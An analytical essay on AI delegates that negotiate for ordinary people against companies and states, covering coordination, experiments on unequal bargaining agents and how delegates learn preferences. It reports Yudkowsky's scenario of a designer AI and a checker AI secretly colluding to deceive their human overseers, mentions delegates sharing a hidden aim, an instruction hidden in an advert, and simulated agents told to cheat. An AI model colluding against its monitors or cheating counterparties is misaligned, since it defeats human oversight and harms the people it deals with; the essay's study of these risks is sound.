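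This assumes that the company's AI systems share its aims. If they don't, the company has the same loyalty problem as the tenant on a larger scale, though it can also afford to hire far more people to look for disloyalty.

### Agreeing before acting

The law could limit companies to delegates no cleverer than the tenant's. Kulveit thinks companies would still have an advantage, because a company could run thousands of delegates that all pursued the same goal and shared all their information. The delegates of thousands of individuals would first have to find out whether the people they represented wanted the same thing.

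The 40,000 tenants together have as much at stake as the letting company. If each paid £30, they could raise £1.2 million and buy a negotiating system as good as the company's. But some would rather have repairs than lower rent, and some are moving out in the spring. A tenant would also benefit from a general rent cut whether or not she had paid, so a delegate that considered only her bank balance might advise her to keep the £30. The delegates could sign a contract under which nobody paid unless 30,000 tenants joined. This would protect those who joined from wasting their money, but anyone who expected enough others to join would still do better by staying out.

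Another of Kulveit's commenters replied that delegates could coordinate much better than human negotiators, so companies would not have all the advantage. That seems right about the practical obstacles, since delegates could find all 40,000 tenants, draft an agreement and check that everyone kept to it, at very little cost. But the commenter assumed that the delegates shared values. People join unions partly because they would be ashamed to let their colleagues down. If the tenant's delegate understood that she felt the same way, it would tell her to pay, but if it looked only at her savings, it would lose her the rent cut. Kulveit accepts that coordination can improve, and he wants developers to prioritize AI that helps with it over other abilities.

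Loyal advice can also make everyone worse off when people compete. David Duvenaud, another author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that ordinary competition produces a race to the bottom even if a person's AI is perfectly aligned with her. Suppose a bakery owner asks her delegate whether to replace her four employees with machines, as the other bakeries in town are doing. The delegate answers that she will probably go out of business if she doesn't. Every other owner's delegate gives the same honest answer. The employees all lose their wages even though no delegate has betrayed anyone.

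### One person's delegate and everyone's delegates

Most AI safety research has been about how one person can get one AI system to do what she wants. Andrew Critch and David Krueger call this single/single delegation in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) and contrast it with multi/multi delegation, in which many people rely on many systems. Their scheme also covers one person with several systems, and several people who share one.

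Critch and Krueger use "single" human stakeholder to mean either one person or an institution so well organised that an AI system can treat it as one. Their terms make Kulveit's point about coordination more precise. The letting company and its thousand delegates are an example of single/multi delegation, while the tenants and their delegates are multi/multi. Making each tenant's delegate perfectly loyal to her solves 40,000 single/single problems, but the tenants still have to find a way to act together. Critch and Krueger don't settle when an institution counts as one stakeholder, and a company with feuding directors might not.

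They also give reasons why success with one person and one system would soon involve more people and more systems. Outsiders would want a share in any powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators could make money by selling copies, and other research groups would try to build their own. If this is right, a method for making loyal delegates would soon reach companies and governments as well as tenants, as Kulveit expects.

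Critch and Krueger set out an optimistic and a pessimistic view of what would happen then. On the optimistic view, people would learn to manage their systems through ordinary politics. Governments agreed in 1987 to ban CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Engineers have also agreed on the internet's basic protocols without anyone in overall charge.

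On the pessimistic view, giving people powerful delegates could be destabilising even if every delegate did as its principal wished. One example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading programs of competing firms interacted in a way that sent US share prices plunging within minutes. Critch and Krueger describe a similar risk in a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all people can think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance greatly, but pollution could increase faster than anyone could control it, and some people might use the upheaval to seize power.

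They don't say which view is right, but recommend working out in technical detail how systems acting for many different people will deal with each other before such systems exist. If delegates were changing an economy in months, fourteen years would be a very long time to wait for a treaty. After the flash crash, regulators introduced rules that pause trading in a share when its price moves too far too fast, a protection that a better trading program for each investor would not have provided.

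A commenter on Greenblatt's post predicted that giving everyone a delegate would cause coordination problems severe enough to lead quickly to war, unless people also had a way of reaching consensus at least as good as today's. The commenter added that 2–4% of people are sociopaths, whose delegates would be less considerate as a result. The prediction of war is hard to assess because the commenter didn't explain how disputes between delegates would lead to it. If delegates obeyed the law, courts could settle many of their disputes.

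### A state that gives its citizens power

Kulveit concludes that loyal delegates are not enough and that people need "something like a state, aligned with empowering its citizens". He does not describe it in any detail. Such a state might pay for the tenants' negotiating system, or forbid the letting company from using a much stronger one against them.

Gradual disempowerment would affect states too, since they would no longer depend on their citizens. In Wiblin's interview, Duvenaud describes liberal democracy as a historical "aberration" that arose because countries with educated, free citizens did better in trade and war. If Duvenaud is right, the process that makes people need the state to empower them also removes the state's main reason to do so. Kulveit's solution would have to be in place before states stop depending on their citizens, with protections that later governments could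 not easily undo.

One reader of Greenblatt's post asked why people weren't paying more attention to banning the kinds of AI that cause the problem. Another replied that enforcing a ban would be easier than getting powerful actors to agree to it, since each would have to give something up. This commenter guessed that the most likely solution would involve AI that helped people coordinate. Delegates might therefore help people reach such an agreement, even if they could not replace it.

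Kulveit wants people to have delegates because otherwise only companies and states would have them. But he thinks they help "at the margin", much less than Greenblatt expects. He also worries that a delegate could faithfully serve wishes that its principal got from an AI-run culture.

### Whether help would come in time

A long comment on Greenblatt's post makes three further objections, one of them about timing. As long as AI systems are fairly weak, what people get out of them depends on their own skill, money and attention. The commenter imagines someone who knows nothing about AI and has no energy left for "some abstract battle about the future of humanity". She is up against corporate lawyers and government departments. Their AI is no better than hers, but they know what to ask it for, and their staff work full time on coming out of the transition ahead of people like her.

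Eventually AI will be good enough that the user's skill won't matter. By then, the commenter argues, it will also be able to do nearly everyone's job, so the people delegates were supposed to protect will already have lost their power.

This objection holds only if delegates become useful to unskilled people no earlier than about the time AI makes those people's work worthless. But reading a lease or warning someone about a committee hearing takes much less ability than replacing a nurse or an electrician. Muse already haggles for people who know nothing about AI. The objection is more convincing about high politics, because a delegate that could outmanoeuvre a finance ministry could probably do most of the jobs in it. So delegates may arrive in time to help people with their own affairs and with simple political acts, such as voting for a party that promises to protect them, but too late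 to help them beat professionals at complicated manoeuvres.

### Who would supply the delegates

The commenter also objects that somebody has to train the delegates to be loyal and pay to run them for people in the United States, or perhaps the whole world, who no longer earn anything. Anyone who wanted more power would see this system as the greatest threat to their plans and try to take it over or shut it down. The system would have to survive for years before its delegates became strong enough to defend it.

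A government could take over without appearing to. It could require delegates to put the law before their users' instructions, which sounds reasonable, and then change the law. If a new act made it illegal to organise a rent strike, every delegate in the country would immediately refuse to help with one. Human organisers sometimes break laws they consider unjust, and some laws have changed because they did. Krier, like most people who want safe delegates, also places the law above the user, so his design has the same weakness.

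Another reader objected that the comment treated "the powers that be" as a single group. Trump and his allies in Silicon Valley were powerful in 2025, but a few years earlier many influential people had refused to deal with them, and they still had to bargain for support within their own party. If several groups had strong AI, some would try to corrupt the system that supplied delegates and others would try to protect it. The reader still expected some corruption, because middlemen try to take a cut of any public spending.

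Rivalry among the powerful gives ordinary people some protection. In many countries, politicians extended the vote partly because they hoped the new voters would support them. But rivals can also want the same thing. Landlords and the housing ministry, for example, may disagree about taxes but both prefer tenants who can't organise. Having many suppliers, as Kapoor and colleagues propose, would also help, since nobody could capture all the delegates by taking over one company, but a law could still bind every supplier.

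### What someone without wealth can offer

In the last objection, the commenter grants that everyone has a loyal delegate. The commenter then asks what a delegate is supposed to do for a labourer who has no savings and whose work nobody needs because robots outclass her at everything she can do, since even the best negotiator can't get much for someone with nothing to bargain with. The commenter sarcastically suggests that perhaps the delegates will organise people to seize the data centres and take politicians hostage.

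People in a democracy still have votes and legal rights, and delegates could help them get more from both. Suppose a politician holds his seat by 2,000 votes, and 3,000 tenants in his district usually stay at home. If their delegates told them what he had done about rents and helped them get to the polls, they could vote him out. A delegate could also claim benefits a tenant didn't know about, or sue a landlord who was counting on her not to. And a state can tax AI companies and share out the money without relying on their generosity.

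These assets matter only if someone enforces them. A vote matters because officials hand over power after an election, and a right matters because police will act on a court's order. If AI replaces the officials and police, the labourer may still have her vote on paper but find that it changes nothing. The objection is therefore strongest for a late stage of disempowerment and much weaker for the present, when employers still need workers and politicians still need votes. A delegate today might advise her to press for things that would be hard to take away later, such as a constitutional right to an income or shares in a public fund.

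Two other replies appear under Kulveit's post. One is that new technology could let people leave a society that disempowered them and live in space colonies, though the labourer would need somebody to pay for her journey. The other is that if nearly all AI systems cared about human welfare, people might live well without power, much as pets do now. In that case people would not go hungry, but they would no longer be in charge.

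The long comment compares the plan to a puzzle in which everyone must press a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, nobody dies, but if more than half press red, everyone who pressed blue dies. Everyone would be safe if they all pressed red, but in any real crowd somebody gets confused or hits the wrong button. The commenter believes that giving everyone a delegate would similarly work only if almost nothing went wrong, but admits that the details don't match. The comparison is rather weak, because the tenant's delegate can get her a better lease whether or not her neighbour has one. It fits elections and rent strikes better, since those need large numbers of people, though not everybody.

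### Agreements that leave humans out

Powerful AIs might also make deals among themselves at people's expense. Two of the reasons Yudkowsky (2022) gives in *AGI ruin* for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone concern plans that rely on several AIs to keep each other in check. He expects that twenty superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) with different goals would cooperate with each other and not with humanity.

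He argues that each party to a deal needs some assurance that the other will keep it. Superintelligences might get this by examining each other's code and working out what the other would do. He thinks humans could not understand the code well enough to tell a sincere promise from a false one, so they could not take part in such deals.

The same problem would affect people who used one AI to check another. In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to turn the universe into staples. A second AI secretly wants paperclips, and its makers expect it to check the designs and report anything dangerous. But the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design, and the checker can verify that commitment. Both then do better by deceiving the humans than by exposing each other.

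Yudkowsky's argument depends on the AIs having aims of their own, so it would not apply to loyal delegates. A loyal delegate would have no reason to make a deal with another AI at its principal's expense. If the tenant's delegate could examine the landlord's delegate and prove that it would keep its word, the tenant's delegate would use that ability to get her a more reliable lease. Principals might then gain from deals that people can't make today because neither side trusts the other.

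Yudkowsky would reject the assumption that delegates would be loyal. He argues in the same list that training alone cannot reliably align very powerful AI, and that people could not look inside it to check. On his view, anyone who imagines billions of loyal delegates is assuming that somebody has already solved the hardest part of the problem. Many delegates would also run on the same few models. If 50 million of them shared a hidden aim, they could cooperate with little need to examine each other's code first.

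*AI Rights for Human Safety* is more optimistic about AIs with their own goals. It argues that if AIs could legally make contracts and own property, they and humans would both gain far more from many small trades over a long period than from war. That might keep the peace between parties that can't easily destroy each other, but it is less reassuring about an AI strong enough to take what it wants. One reader also asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own all the property. If they did, people would have avoided a war but still lost their power. Drago and Laine would forbid AI systems from owning anything.

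Loyal delegates can also make deals that leave other people out. Suppose a letting company, its insurer and its repair contractor each have a perfectly faithful delegate. The three agree on a long contract that lets the contractor take longer over repairs in the cheaper flats in return for lower pay. A tenant in one of those flats has an equally faithful delegate, but it was not a party to the contract and may not be clever enough to work out why her boiler has been broken for three weeks.

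## What happens when delegates of unequal strength deal with each other

Kulveit predicted that a company's expensive delegate would beat an ordinary person's cheap one, but he had almost no money to test this. Other researchers have since had AI agents of different strengths bargain with each other, mostly over imaginary goods but in one case over real ones.

### A second-hand market in Anthropic's office

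Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market held for 69 of the company's San Francisco employees in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each agent was given those answers as instructions and $100 to spend. From then on, the employees could not intervene. Their agents posted adverts on the office chat system, haggled in ordinary English and closed deals. In the market where employees actually handed over the goods afterwards, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

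Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Nobody knew that the models differed. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random, any advantage Opus had could not be due to keen hagglers choosing it.

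Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the average was about $20, so each difference was roughly an eighth of the average. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about three times in 100 for sellers and once or twice in 100 for buyers. People with Opus agents also closed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents.

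One seller got $65 for her broken bicycle when Opus represented her and $38 from the same buyer when Haiku did. Opus also sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, after asking for $60 and letting several buyers bid against each other. Haiku asked $40 for it and came down to $35.

Anthropic warns that the price differences may overstate how much better Opus bargains. The agents chose whom to deal with, so Opus may have got better prices by finding more eager buyers rather than by bargaining harder.

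The employees then rated the deals without knowing which model had made them. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time.

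Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. But the survey covered so few people that it could easily have missed a real preference. People comparing two piles of used goods also probably care more about what is in them than about a couple of dollars per item. Still, a tenant would find it even harder to tell that a better lease was possible, because she sees only the one her delegate got her, while these employees could compare four sets of results.

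Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard. Sellers who did this got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference fell to about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who did this paid no less than other buyers. In this market, telling a weaker model to bargain hard did not make up for its weakness.

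The participants were volunteers and colleagues trading things they could easily do without. The company that designed the study also made the models behind all the agents, and it charges more for the stronger one. The experiment is good evidence that one Claude model out-bargained another over used goods. It is weaker evidence about negotiations over rents or wages, where the other side may be a company that bargains professionally.

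### Weak buyers and weak sellers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and houses at real retail prices. The seller's agent knew roughly what each item had cost wholesale, and the buyer's agent didn't. To measure the effect of using a weaker agent, the researchers took deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the best bargainers, as a baseline and replaced one side with a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1–2% more, and weaker sellers accepted 7–14% less. The average price was over $1.4 million, so these percentages mostly reflect the house sales.

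Most people deal with companies as buyers, so the smaller figure is more relevant. If a weak delegate cost the tenant 2% on a rent of £1,380 a month, she would lose about £330 a year. If she overpaid by 2% on everything, the effect would be like having an income about 2% lower. That loss would not grow from year to year, as the loss from a lower return on savings does.

The weakest models also made mistakes without being outwitted. Qwen2.5-7B, small enough to run on a home computer, agreed to exceed its user's budget in about 12% of cases. Several models told the seller their users' budgets and then paid more than the list price. A person who runs a small model at home to escape the platforms might therefore get a more loyal but less competent delegate.

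*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested newer models in 9,840 negotiations. In each, a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how well the product was likely to sell. The table gives the buyer's share of the joint gains when OpenAI's strong GPT-5.2 and weaker GPT-5-mini played each role.

| | GPT-5-mini sells | GPT-5.2 sells |
|---|---|---|
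| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 41.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 52.3% | 37.9% |

The stronger model does better as either buyer or seller. A buyer who upgrades to it gains about ten percentage points against a seller using the weaker model, but less than three against a seller using the stronger one. A tenant whose landlord already uses the best model might therefore get very little from paying for a better delegate.

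### When the better model loses

The pattern does not hold when the two agents come from different companies. Liang and Xu had the leading models of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain with each other. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 67% of the gains as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller, although it is a highly capable model. Gemini opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the gains, while Qwen, as a seller, mostly made passive counter-offers that just added a margin to its costs.

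A model that is better at most things may still be worse at bargaining. The evidence supports Kulveit best in the case he imagined, a cheap and an expensive model from the same company.

Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, go further and report that better models are no better at negotiating. They compared only four models and mainly studied how the timing and firmness of an agent's concessions compare with a human's. Two agents could concede equally clumsily and still end up with different amounts of money, so this result doesn't refute the others. But it is a reason to doubt that bargaining skill will improve automatically with every new release.

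### What makes a delegate strong

Money can buy other advantages besides a better model. In *Agentic Inequality* (2025), Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues ask whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. They judge how good an agent is by its intelligence, speed, reliability, access to other software and how well its temperament suits the task.

Money can also buy more computation for each decision, which lets a model reason at length before it answers or follow a procedure that makes it work out what the other side wants and plan each round. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) added such a procedure to 13 models and tested them on exercises from business-school negotiation courses. The weaker models improved a lot and the best ones only a little. In the exercises with several issues to settle, Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 rose from twelfth place to seventh. Liang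 and Xu found that making GPT-5.2 reason for longer led to quicker deals but did not change how the two sides split the gains.

Neither result fits Kulveit's expectation that the side that spends more on thinking will win, but neither refutes it, because he had in mind a company that outspends a person many times over on the same dispute. A fair test would let one side think far longer than the other.

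Information can matter as much as intelligence. Some sellers know better than the customer what she needs, as a heating engineer does when he inspects her boiler. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), Erlei and Meub simulated such markets with GPT-5.1 agents on both sides. The customers' agents looked at the price and gave too little weight to how the seller made his profit. An engineer could offer such an agent a cheap visit and then sell its customer a repair she didn't need.

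Knowing what the other side wants seems to help less. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told some agents what their opponents cared about. The agents understood this quickly but often made concessions without getting anything in return, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. The two ruby sales fit this, since Opus opened $20 higher than Haiku and finished $30 higher.

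A company can also run many copies of its agent, so that one is always free to answer at once. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. Every model they tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that offering better quality did. A customer's delegate could avoid this mistake by waiting for several offers, which has almost no downside. Extra copies may help less on a single hard question. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which near-identical agents mostly repeated each other's work.

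In Liang and Xu's experiments, how much delay hurt each side mattered more than any of this. When the two GPT models bargained, the buyer got about 67% of the gains if delay hurt mainly the seller, and about 26% if it hurt mainly the buyer. The experimenters told both agents how much delay would hurt each side. In real life, the tenant's delegate could pretend she was in no hurry, but the landlord's delegate knows when her lease runs out.

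A person's skill at instructing a delegate may be another source of strength, though the studies disagree. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for agents that then held about 120,000 negotiations. Warmth, dominance and planning all affected the results. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, only described the style they wanted in a short interview and could not see what worked and try again. If practice explains the disagreement, a letting company that handles thousands of leases will get much more of it than a tenant who signs one every two years.

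Finally, a delegate can gain by cheating. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents, each with goods to sell. When they told 20 of the agents to exploit the others, that group's average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent. Most of the extra money came from selling things the agents had never had. A loyal delegate that stays within the law can't copy that strategy, however clever it is. The simulated platform let agents advertise goods they didn't own, but a real one could remove most of this advantage by holding the buyer's money until the goods arrived.

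### Whether the gap is closing

Cheap models are already making fewer serious mistakes. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest group of models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did. Nearly all the bad contracts came from two older models that don't reason before they answer. Once every cheap model can reason, a delegate should rarely sign a contract that leaves its principal worse off than no deal.

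*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, some of which still accepted losing deals. The weaker models did better only with expensive items, where a wide range of prices suits both sides and a mistake matters less. If that holds outside the laboratory, people who mostly make small purchases will be the last to benefit from a mediocre delegate.

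It is much less clear that the split between strong and weak delegates is getting more equal. The disadvantage for a weak buyer was 1–2% in the 2025 study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues and about 12% in Project Deal, which used newer models, but the goods were too different to show that the gap has grown. Both sides can look up a new car's list price, while nobody knows what a broken folding bicycle is worth, so a skilled bargainer has more to win on the bicycle. The tenant's lease is probably more like the car if her building has 50 identical flats, and more like the bicycle if she rents an odd attic above a shop.

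Both models in Project Deal were available to the public, so ordinary customers already face the gap between them. Nobody outside the AI companies can say how far public models lag behind those the companies restrict or keep to themselves, because outsiders can't enter an unreleased model in a bargaining experiment. Sharp and colleagues want researchers to start by tracking the difference between free and premium agents, and how many people at each income level use them.

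It also makes sense to compare unequal delegates with the current situation, where the tenant negotiates alone against a letting agent who does it every day. In the PieArena exercises, GPT-5 did at least as well as trained business students. A tenant with a delegate of that quality might lose slightly to a stronger one and still get a better lease than she could have negotiated herself. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether unequal agents would be any worse than the inequalities people live with now.

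### Vouchers, equal budgets and pooled bargaining

Krier would give people vouchers for delegates or a basic allowance of computation. Sharp and colleagues discuss a similar idea, "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people had better agents or more of them. They compare this to the basic goods that the philosopher John Rawls thought a just society owes its citizens.

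A voucher would help most if its holder would otherwise have no delegate, or one that overspends her budget. It would do less for someone who already has a decent delegate and faces a company with an excellent one. In Liang and Xu's table, a buyer in that position gains less than three points by switching to the best model. The company would also still have its records of thousands of earlier leases, its many copies and its ability to wait. Richer people could add their own money to their vouchers. Sharp and colleagues warn that if the government bought every delegate from one supplier, it could weaken competition and leave everyone dependent on that supplier.

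*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) suggests that every user's agent could start with the same amount of a special currency and use it to bid for scarce resources. If agents bid this way for clinic appointments, for example, a wealthy patient's agent could not use the patient's wealth to outbid the others. This removes the effect of wealth inside the market, as long as nobody can buy the currency with ordinary money.

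In Project Deal, all 69 people started with $100, but those with the weaker model still got worse prices. This suggests that equal budgets would have to come with fairly equal models. Equal budgets are also hard to apply to a lease, since the landlord wants to be paid in pounds.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* mentions another remedy, giving agents credentials so that each deals only with others of similar ability. But general ability was a poor predictor of which model would win when Gemini bargained with Qwen. The credentials would therefore have to be based on tests of bargaining, and a company could submit a deliberately weakened version of its agent for the test. The tenant also can't choose her opponent if she wants a particular flat, so her landlord would have to be willing, or legally required, to use a weaker delegate with her.

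Pooled bargaining addresses more of the sources of strength than the other remedies do. A group of tenants can afford a better model and more computation than any of them could alone. They can also compare leases to learn what the company has accepted from others. The group can wait longer if members whose leases run for another year refuse to sign early until the company has settled with everyone. But it has to agree on what to ask for and persuade people to pay their share. Pooling does nothing for someone whose situation is unusual, such as the tenant in the attic.

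The law can also reduce how much a delegate's strength matters. Many of Erlei and Meub's simulated markets broke down when customers and experts dealt with each other only once, but those with a liability rule kept working. If the heating engineer has to pay when a repair fails, the tenant's delegate doesn't need to know much about boilers to protect her from a bad repair. But the rule doesn't limit the price, so a stronger delegate could still charge her too much for a good one.

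### An experiment that could settle the dispute

None of these studies varied the sources of strength separately with real people and large stakes. Researchers could recruit several thousand tenants whose leases were about to end, along with their landlords, and randomly give each side a weaker or stronger delegate from one of several companies. They would separately vary how much computation each delegate could use, whether it could see what similar tenants paid, and whether it acted for one tenant or for a group. Tenants would need a guarantee that their rent would not exceed the landlord's first offer.

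Before bargaining, both sides would tell the researchers in confidence the worst terms they would accept. Nobody would have a reason to lie, because these figures would not affect the deal, and the researchers could use them to calculate each side's share of the possible gain. If rents typically end up within about 5% of the asking price (one standard deviation), detecting a 2% difference would take around 100 tenants in each group, and detecting a 0.5% difference would take about 1,600.

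The most informative comparison would give the landlord's delegate ten times as much computation as the tenant's, then a hundred times, then a thousand. Kulveit's argument implies that the tenant's rent would rise at each step, even if her own delegate was competent and could see every comparable lease. If the rent stopped rising after the first step, a decent delegate paid for with a voucher would protect her almost as well as the best one on the market. The researchers would have to repeat the experiment as new models came out, because the result might not hold for them.

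## Whether a delegate knows what its person wants and acts on it

A skilled negotiator is little use to the tenant if it negotiates for the wrong thing. Suppose she would pay £40 a month more for a bedroom that faces away from the road. Her delegate might not realise this and get her a cheaper flat above a bus stop. Or it might know her preference and take that flat anyway, because the landlord hid an instruction in the advert or because its training rewarded closing deals quickly. Asking her more questions would help with the first problem but not the second.

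### How a delegate learns what someone wants

To learn what its person wants, a delegate can interview her, read her messages and past purchases, watch her choose between examples, or let her correct it as it works. In an interview she can explain her reasons, but she may not mention things she takes for granted. Her history shows what she did, but not whether she had a choice. If she has always rented cheap flats on main roads, a delegate could conclude from her records that she likes them, even if they were all she could afford.

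Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with examples. They had 267 US adults choose between 13 pairs of gambles and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, with real money at stake. One agent, based on Claude Opus 4.5, saw only a person's choices, and another saw only her instructions. Both then predicted what she would choose in 13 new pairs. The agent that saw her choices was right 74% of the time, the one that saw her instructions 71%, and one given no information about her 65%. Two past choices were as useful as the instructions, as long as they weren't easy ones.

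People seem to have trouble putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions based on a person's 13 choices, an agent that followed those instructions was right 73% of the time. When one agent did better than another, 56% of people picked it as the one that understood them better, which is not clearly better than guessing.

When instructions and examples pointed to different choices, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. A person's choice of AI company may therefore affect whether her delegate gives more weight to what she says or to what she usually does. But gambles with known prizes and odds are much simpler than leases, so examples might help either less or more when a delegate is choosing a flat.

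An agent can apply a correction too broadly. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people in the UK build agents to represent them on home energy questions. One participant opposed social tariffs, which are cheaper energy rates for poorer households, and Fell updated the agent to reflect this. The agent then treated that opinion as a general rule and opposed another proposal involving a social tariff, on which the participant was neutral.

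### Tests of AI copies of real people

Researchers test how well a model can learn one person's views by building an AI copy of her and comparing its answers with hers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,052 US adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spent two hours asking each person about their life and opinions, and a model then used the transcript to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The copies matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

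Park and colleagues have since revised the study, using Claude Opus 5.5 and adding copies based on people's answers to other survey questions. The table shows how often each method matched a person's original answer.

| What the prediction is based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
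| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Comparing copies with people's own consistency makes the copies look better than they are. Giving everyone the most common answer is already 75% as accurate as asking people again, while the best copies in the table are 92% as accurate. But the best copies do capture something individual, since they agreed with the person they represented 73% of the time and with a model that knew nothing about that person 64% of the time. Copies based on demographics agreed more often with that model than with the person.

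Participants also played five games with real money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger or paying into a shared pot. The interview and survey answers did not make the copies better at predicting these choices, and the copies did no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. The interviews helped the model predict what people would say about politics or religion, but not how generous or trusting they would be with real money.

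Copies also perform poorly on unfamiliar subjects. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each copy its person's answers to more than 500 questions, then tested it in 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and job applications. The copies were 74.8% accurate on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. Copies given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

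Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had copies that did the same. The average correlation was 0.20, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship. For copies based on demographics it was 0.145, so the 500 answers helped a little. The copies were too similar to one another, relied on stereotypes and behaved more rationally than the people they represented. Newer models may do better, but Park and colleagues used one of the best models of late 2026 and still found no improvement in the games.

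Fine-tuning may work better than giving the model more to read. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller, openly published model that reached 75.2% on the survey, but it had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. A company with millions of users might have similar data about leases, but an individual who runs her own delegate would not. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a benchmark in which giving a chat model a description of someone did not improve its predictions about her. In the same benchmark, the training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant made it behave less like real people.

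### Why a good average can hide the worst mistakes

A copy can score well even if it is right only when its principal is like everyone else. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built profiles of 14,000 Europeans from their answers to the European Social Survey and had two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, answer 15 other questions for them. The models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone with that profile, but at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. Real people's answers correlated at 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so the copies gave more typical answers than the people they were copying.

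Running the models again recovered little of the missing variety. If the tenant's delegate assumes she wants what a typical 34-year-old renter wants, asking it five times will mostly produce the same assumption.

People with unusual personalities have a similar problem. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026), models read people's Facebook posts and filled in a personality questionnaire for them. The models did better for people near the middle of each trait than for people at the extremes, and reading more posts did not reliably help. These were older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so current ones may do better.

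Suppose the tenant's delegate makes 100 choices for her. In 90 of them she wants what nearly everyone wants, and each mistake would cost her £1. In the other ten she wants something unusual, such as a flat above the ground floor because someone once broke into her home, and each mistake would cost her £100. A delegate that always makes the typical choice is right 90% of the time, but it loses her £1,000 of the £1,090 at stake and so saves her only about 8% of the money.

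Fell saw something like this with electric cars. Several participants opposed a plan to slow down charging when renewable power was scarce, because they might need the car in an emergency. Whenever an agent and its principal disagreed about the plan, the agent supported it. The agents had no information about how these people used their cars, so they talked about the benefits to the grid. The agents did best on questions where the participants mostly agreed with each other and personal details mattered least.

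### Copying or correcting a person's attitude to risk

Two people can want the same things, agree about the odds and still choose differently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who both like a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one. They have a 50% chance of getting into the fashionable restaurant and are certain to get into the dull one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate books the dull restaurant.

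The standard way to compare such choices is by expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is:

EU(A) = Σ p(Sᵢ) × u(A | Sᵢ)

Here p(Sᵢ) is the probability of a situation and u(A | Sᵢ) is the value of action A in that situation. If the dull restaurant is worth 10, the fashionable one 22 and no dinner 0, taking the chance is worth 11, so Nate is right by this measure. But the measure doesn't reflect how far apart the outcomes are. A coin toss where you win 10 or lose 1 has the same average as one where you win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001, and hardly anyone would treat them alike. Most people avoid risk to some degree.

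Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design an agent's attitude to risk. A "proxy" copies its user's attitude, while an "off-the-shelf tool" has one that its developers set or tightly limit to get good results. Developers have some reason to set limits, because a delegate that copies a reckless user could harm other people.

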